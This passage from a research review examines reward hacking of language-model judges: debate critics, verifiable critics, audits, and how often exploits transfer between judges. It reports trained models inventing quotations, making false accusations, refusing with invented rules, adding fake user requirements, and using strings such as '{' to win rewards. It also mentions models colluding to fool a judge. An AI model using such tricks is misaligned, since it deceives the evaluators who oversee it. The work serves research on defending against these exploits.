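The critic also helped when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This was a mild test, because an instruction is easier to override than a habit learned in training.

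Two simpler changes did not help. The policy exploited the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster when the policy had to write short numbered steps.

### Why critiques had to be short

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic was supposed to help the judge but instead exploited its preference for long texts. The critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the critic has an advantage because it can adapt its argument to the solution, whereas the solver has to anticipate every objection.

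They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. Training was stable at all three limits. The critic still used bold text and capitals, and still accused solutions of "catastrophic" flaws. It also raised genuine objections, such as to skipped steps, and quibbled about the wording of the problem.

In most runs, the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because agreeing with the solver earned it no reward. Kenton and colleagues accept this behaviour because only the solver's answer matters in the end, and they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of the facts. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so the limit that prevents one kind of exploitation could let some wrong solutions through.

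The problem was worse when the judge had to answer briefly and without reasoning. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply to the critique made this judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a critique alone. A reply did not help the normal judge.

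In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic did learn to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. As Kenton and colleagues recount, reward hacking grew worse during training, yet the solver became more accurate. Both can happen if the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose spurious critiques reduce its acceptance of correct solutions from 90% to 40%, and of wrong ones from 60% to 10%. The judge then rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so training continues to favour them.

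The two experiments differed in several ways, and neither shows which difference mattered most. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their policy could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues themselves think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

### Does the critic have to learn?

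Kenton and colleagues also tried frozen critics in preliminary experiments, but these worked no better than having no critic. They conclude that the critic must train alongside the solver.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, got a different result without training any model. For each question, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. They imitated training the solver by choosing the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest, and training the critic by choosing the most damaging critiques. On ten programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised that score but reduced accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on the programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs.

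The main comparison covered only 28 questions, and the researchers say it doesn't settle whether critics need training. Selection also favours a frozen critic more than training does, because it treats each question separately, so the solver can't learn from one question what the critic will overlook on the next.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on five combinations of models and tasks, without any training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. It helped only when the critic was better at classifying answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

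Kenton and colleagues found that this information can be hard to convey to a judge. They gave the critic correct labels during training. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it had to convince the frozen judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

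Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a more elaborate form of debate, designed to stop a dishonest debater from hiding an error in a step that is too hard to check. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a claim on which it thinks the estimator is wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check. The estimator's penalty is

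(probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. An estimator that always answers 50% pays 0.25.

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long texts. The estimator did not reliably improve, and the prover hardly changed. Many of the smaller claims had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou argue that a game can reward honesty in theory without being learnable in practice. But the models learned too little for the experiment to show how this kind of debate would work with more capable ones.

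### Critics whose claims can be checked

A critic that has to persuade a judge can win with a false accusation. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by sending the critic's claim to an outside validator. The critic reads the policy's output and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input that will make a program fail. If the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. Both models then train on the results with DPO.

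The method rests on a simple equivalence. An output passes every possible check only if it passes the one it is most likely to fail:

reward for a fully correct output = lowest result across all checks

A perfect critic would always find that check, so the validator would need to run only one. In an experiment with eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts written by an 8-billion-parameter policy from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% using 438,949 checks. Training on a frozen reward model reached 72.3%.

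Wu and colleagues then tested which parts of the method mattered, using a policy with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Validator replaced with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

With the frozen critic, the policy learned to write fewer facts. The share of the critic's accusations that were false soon rose to about 81%, as the policy learned to avoid the errors that the critic tended to flag. The share for the trained critic was about 60% late in training. The frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but the trained critic led to almost four more correct facts per biography, along with one more wrong one.

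In programming, the critic wrote test cases. The share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy solved only two more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, after training with the trained critic (93.3%) than with the frozen one (92.1%).

These experiments support Kenton and colleagues' view that a critic should keep learning. They also show how much the method depends on the validator, since with random verdicts the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

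### Correct labels for a sample of outputs

Known answers can also correct the training directly, without a critic. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) first shows why some outside information is necessary. Suppose a judge accepts two different answers to a problem, and only one is correct. The judge's scores, the policy's outputs and every training update would be the same if the other answer were correct. A method that uses only these records therefore can't guarantee that it will suppress the wrong answer and keep the right one.

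This limit applies to a KL penalty and to any monitor that uses only the training records. It doesn't apply if developers know something else about the task, for example that a single opening brace can't be a solution. A critic can help for the same reason, if it has information about the answer that the judge missed.

Moya and colleagues add information through audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is really correct. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts the policy's output, and h the probability that the output is accepted but wrong. Ordinary training changes the policy's parameters in the direction that increases p, the gradient ∇p. The simplest correction subtracts the direction that increases h:

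∇p − λ∇h

where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the judge accepts every correct output, then p − h is the probability of a correct output. With λ = 1, the corrected training is therefore the same as training on the true answers.

Developers can estimate ∇h without auditing everything. If they audit a random quarter of the accepted outputs and count each error four times, the estimate is right on average, though it can be noisy when there are few audits.

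Moya and colleagues also developed a projected version, which removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. If acceptance rises as before while accepted errors become rarer, correct outputs must become more common. This works only if the correction outweighs the reward's push towards errors:

λ‖v‖² > ∇h · ∇p

where v is the part of ∇h that remains after the projection. The audits must also continue to represent the errors that the policy makes as it changes.

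To test this, the researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker examined only the last two of the answer's 12 digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model had already been taught to produce some correct answers and some copies of the hint. Each run lasted 20 rounds, with 320 responses in total, and the researchers repeated it five times.

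| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted by checker | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Simple correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The checker accepted almost the same share of answers from every trained model, whether 2% or 98% of the model's answers were correct. When a quarter of the accepted responses were audited, the projected correction needed an average of only 72 labels per run. It improved accuracy sooner than the simple correction, reaching 85.0% after five rounds of full auditing while the simple correction reached 65.6%, but it had no advantage by the end.

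This case was easy to audit. Copying the hint was a common error from the start, so even a small sample contained many examples, and a program supplied perfect labels. A rare exploit might not appear in the audits until the policy had begun to use it often. The theory also assumes that the judge never rejects correct work, but real judges do.

### Tasks without known answers

Audits of essays or medical advice would have to rely on people or a stronger model. The correction would miss any error persuasive enough to fool these auditors, and many errors fooled the people in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

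A critic with a validator can cover the checkable parts of such a task. In a biography, these include dates and places but not whether the text emphasises the right events or reads well. Rewarding only these parts can also distort the rest. Pham and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to copy its sources.

Debate is the most promising of these methods for open-ended tasks because it needs no known answers during training. However, Kenton and colleagues tested it only on mathematics, and they expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Developers would also find it harder to set the rules of the debate. Without known answers, they would still notice a critic that wins almost every time, but they might miss one that wins somewhat too often by making false accusations.

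Even in theory, debate gives a reliable signal only if both sides try to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. For open-ended tasks, they suggest training smaller models and measuring the results with a more powerful judge kept out of training. That would be a useful first test, though people would still have to check the outputs that the more powerful judge scored highly.

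## Whether a trick that fools one judge fools another

Judge ensembles, judge rotation and hidden judges all depend on the assumption that an output which exploits one judge will usually fail with another. When it does fail, the other judges in an ensemble can outvote the one that was fooled, a newly rotated judge can withhold the reward, and a hidden judge can reveal the exploit. If the judges share the same error, adding another helps little and may even make a false improvement look real. Experiments have found that exploits transfer strongly between some judges and hardly at all between others.

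### Exploits that carried over

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school mathematics, then had four other models judge its answers. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted before and after training. Depth is Wang's measure of exploitation, from 0 (no more wrong answers accepted than before) to 1 (all wrong answers accepted). The last column gives the share of all answers, right or wrong, that each judge accepted, calculated from Zhou's error rates. Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed at about 20%.

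| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Depth | All answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (gave the reward) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 | 72%, 92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 | 81%, 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 | 66%, 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 | 65%, 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 | 54%, 58% |

The policy fooled Gemma, a model from another company, almost as much as it fooled the judge it had trained on. A developer who used Gemma as a hidden judge would have seen its acceptance rate rise from 81% to 93% and probably concluded that the policy had improved. Llama would have been a better choice because its acceptance rate rose by only 5 points while the training judge's rose by 20, a mismatch that would have been a warning.

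These figures come from the run with the weakest transfer of the three. Across all three runs, Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimously accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training. Llama must have accepted at least that share itself, so its average depth was about 0.33 or higher.

Transfer also occurred in the opposite direction, from Gemma to Qwen. When Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts, the model learned to exploit them in some runs but not in others. Zhou checked two of the exploited runs with Qwen3-4B, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35% to 62% in one and 64% in the other. In a run without exploitation, the share was 31% at the end, so training alone didn't make the answers more acceptable to Qwen.

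In Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges, the policies that wrote deceptive outputs also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with a reference model's. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training. The table shows the scores of two policies based on Llama-3.1-8B and, for comparison, two other models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
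| Policy trained with a 4B judge that scores single responses | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Policy trained with an 8B judge that compares two responses | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to write as well as o3, and the outputs show how the policies earned these scores. The first policy refused requests by citing invented rules. The second added requirements to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own and mark down the competing response for ignoring them. The scores in the table are corrected for style. Without the correction, the second policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

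The first policy did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, and policies based on Qwen models did not reach similar scores. Liu and colleagues used only GPT-4.1, one of the benchmark's two standard judges, because its results are more reproducible than Gemini 2.5's. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge used to train the training judges, so the scores don't show whether the deception would work on another company's model.

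In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, text tuned to raise a judge's scores also raised scores from judges not used in the tuning.

### Exploits that stayed with one judge

When the training judge's score rises but the gold judge's score falls, the exploit has failed to fool the gold judge, which is evidence against general transfer. This happened with all the non-reasoning judges in Liu and colleagues' study, even though they had been trained on the gold judge's scores.

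Wang tested transfer between judges of similar size by having Llama-3.2-3B score wrong answers that had fooled Qwen2.5 judges during training. The depth with the Llama judge was between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges. For answers that had fooled the smallest, it was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other. The negative value means that the Llama judge accepted these answers less often than the policy's wrong answers from before training. The Llama judge was not hard to fool directly, since policies trained on it reached depths of 0.83 and 0.80.

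Even the partial transfer from the larger Qwen judges may be overstated, because Wang re-scored only answers that the training judge had accepted. Judges tend to accept some of the same wrong answers even before training, so this selection alone could raise the Llama judge's acceptance rate. Wang's answer-checking program also marked some correct answers as wrong, including 12 in a sample of 50 supposedly wrong answers that the strongest Qwen judge had accepted from the larger policy.

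Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar mix of errors in their weak and strong rubric judges, which suggests that the two share weaknesses but doesn't show that the same responses fool both. The weak judge made many more errors, so the strong judge must have noticed many omissions of the kind that the weak one missed. The researchers counted a credit as an error only if all three judges on their hidden panel rejected it, so the count leaves out any exploit that fooled even one of the three.

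In the image experiments by Hong and colleagues, PickScore, UnifiedReward and VQAScore (which measures how well a picture matches its prompt) did not rise steadily with any of the training rewards. Training on HPS did raise scores from the LAION aesthetic predictor, and both build on CLIP. But PickScore also builds on CLIP, so a shared component doesn't guarantee transfer.

The generators nevertheless produced distorted objects with every reward, and most of the judges often failed to prefer a clean picture to a distorted one. A hidden judge that can't detect a defect such as duplicated limbs won't reveal it, even when no exploit transfers and the judge's score doesn't rise. Combining several judges that miss the same defect doesn't help.

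### Crude tricks and persuasive errors

One explanation for the mixed results is that crude tricks exploit the quirks of a particular judge, while persuasive wrong answers exploit weaknesses that judges share. A judge without a reference answer has to rely partly on how convincing a solution looks, and different judges may find the same things convincing.

Zhou describes this mathematically. Let s be how convincing a wrong answer looks, and let q₁(s) and q₂(s) be the probabilities that two judges accept it. If both probabilities rise with s and the judges' errors are otherwise independent, then

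share accepted by both = average of q₁(s) × q₂(s) ≥ (average of q₁(s)) × (average of q₂(s))

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and two judges each accept 80% of those and 20% of the rest, deciding independently within each group. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers, and both accept 34%, compared with 25% if their errors were unrelated overall. If training against the first judge makes every wrong answer convincing, each judge accepts 80% and both accept 64%, even though the second judge was not used in training.

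Zhou's data fit this account. After training, Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accepted the same 581 wrong answers from the policy, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. For 255 wrong answers, acceptance by all three judges was new, and for 117 of these, no judge had accepted the policy's answer before training. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter after training and had a clean structure, so the policy was not relying on length.

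Code judges also make overlapping errors, even when no policy has been trained against them. Zhou had three models judge programs written by an untrained policy. The judges accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs. All three accepted the same 16%, which is 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

Lyu and colleagues' tests of empty answers show how much judges can differ in their response to crude tricks. The table gives the share of mathematics problems on which each judge accepted each of two of these answers.

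| Judge | "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 84.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fine-tuned as a judge | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13% | 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.5% |
| xVerify-0.5B | at most 0.4% | at most 0.4% |

Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 are both from the same company and from 2026, but a policy that had learned to write "{" to fool the first would get no reward from the second. Requiring both judges to approve an answer would stop that exploit.

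*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which again involved no training, gave 14 judges that can read images and text an explanation along with each answer. Plausible explanations made 12 of them more willing to accept answers; the exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Explanations that didn't match the answer made all 14 stricter, so the judges were not simply responding to extra text.

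Other results don't fit the division into crude and persuasive tricks. Openers such as "Thought process:" are as crude as "{", but they fooled judges from several companies in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The fake refusals in Liu and colleagues' study also used fairly crude devices, such as a false end-of-response marker, yet they worked on the gold judge, and the policy did well with GPT-4.1.

Wang's results are also hard to explain this way. The answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge were fluent solutions with the same kinds of mistakes as the answers that fooled the larger judges, but they hardly fooled the Llama judge.

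The difference may come from how selective the training judge is. By the end of training, the smallest Qwen judge accepted about 99% of wrong answers, so a wrong answer hardly needed to be convincing to earn a high score. The largest accepted about half, so wrong answers had to be more convincing. If this is right, training on a stronger judge leads to fewer exploits, but each one is more likely to fool other judges. Wang didn't measure how convincing the answers were, so the data can't confirm this explanation.

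An exploit transfers if the second judge uses the same shortcut as the first. Judges can share crude shortcuts as well as subtle ones, so the type of flaw is only a rough guide to whether an exploit will transfer.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

Tests on fixed sets of examples show how often judges' errors coincide before any policy has tried to exploit them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Together, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8%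 for the best single model.

Question difficulty explains little of this overlap. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, and the grouping accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. A shared bias explains more. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their verdicts were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all items.

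Choosing judges from different companies doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, 0.40 among three Gemini models, and only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open models. Capability therefore seemed to matter more than the company. But the smaller models differed partly because they were less accurate, judging 66% of the examples correctly compared with 89% for the leading models. A vote of GPT, Claude and Grok models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 judges.

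*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, found a larger gap, with an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Some of its 21 judges seem to have differed only in their prompts, which could account for part of that gap. Even the correlation across families is high enough to limit how much a vote among judges can help.

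Shared training data could cause such overlaps, since language models generally learn from large collections of web text. The strongest evidence is Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, in which reward models trained from the same pretrained model were more likely to overrate each other's choices. But web text alone can't explain why leading models share so few errors with open ones. Fine-tuning on preference judgments doesn't explain the overlap among leading models. When *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used GRPO to fine-tune three open models as judges, their average error correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.15.

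A more specific possibility is that a judge trained by distillation, which means learning to copy another model's outputs, may inherit that model's weaknesses. This would explain why, in Liu and colleagues' study, high gold scores came only from training with judges that had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning. When the researchers used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning it, the scores it gave rose quickly but the gold scores improved very little.

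But copying the gold judge's reasoning may also have made the judges stricter. Simple tricks would then have failed, and the policies would have had to find ones that fool strong judges in general. The Arena-Hard scores somewhat support this second explanation, because they came from GPT-4.1, and none of the judges had been distilled from it. Distillation also can't explain Zhou's results, where the judges were existing models that Zhou had not trained on each other's outputs.

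### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would control how the judges are made as well as which flaws the policy can find. It could start with mathematics, where known answers make it unnecessary to trust another judge:

1. Make several judges from one base model. Some learn only from correct labels, and others copy the reasoning of one of two teachers. Add judges from other families, and choose versions with similar accuracy so that skill doesn't explain the differences.
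2. Train the same policy against each judge separately. In half of the runs, plant crude strings as Lyu and colleagues did, but adjust the doses so that exposure is similar with every judge that accepts them. In the other half, let the policy find its own exploits.
3. At regular intervals, have every judge and both teachers score all the policy's outputs, including those that the training judge rejected. This avoids the selection effect in Wang's test.
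4. For each pair of judges, calculate

transfer = depth with the second judge / depth with the training judge

In Zhou's table, this ratio is 0.89 for Gemma and 0.23 for Llama.

If distillation is the main cause, transfer should be high between judges with the same teacher and between each judge and its own teacher, but low between judges with different teachers. If the type of flaw matters most, persuasive errors should transfer regardless of teacher, while the planted strings should transfer only to judges that accept them. If the result depends on how selective the training judge is, exploits of the stricter judges should transfer best. Each setting would need several runs, since Zhou's Gemma policy exploited its judge in only three of five runs. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with open-ended tasks, but people would have to check the outputs, with enough time to notice persuasive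 mistakes.

Developers could use the same measurements to choose judges for an ensemble or a rotation, but low transfer between two judges would not prove that the combination is safe. Training on both judges rewards a policy for fooling both, an incentive that is missing when it trains on only one. When Zhou used the unanimous vote of three judges as the reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.
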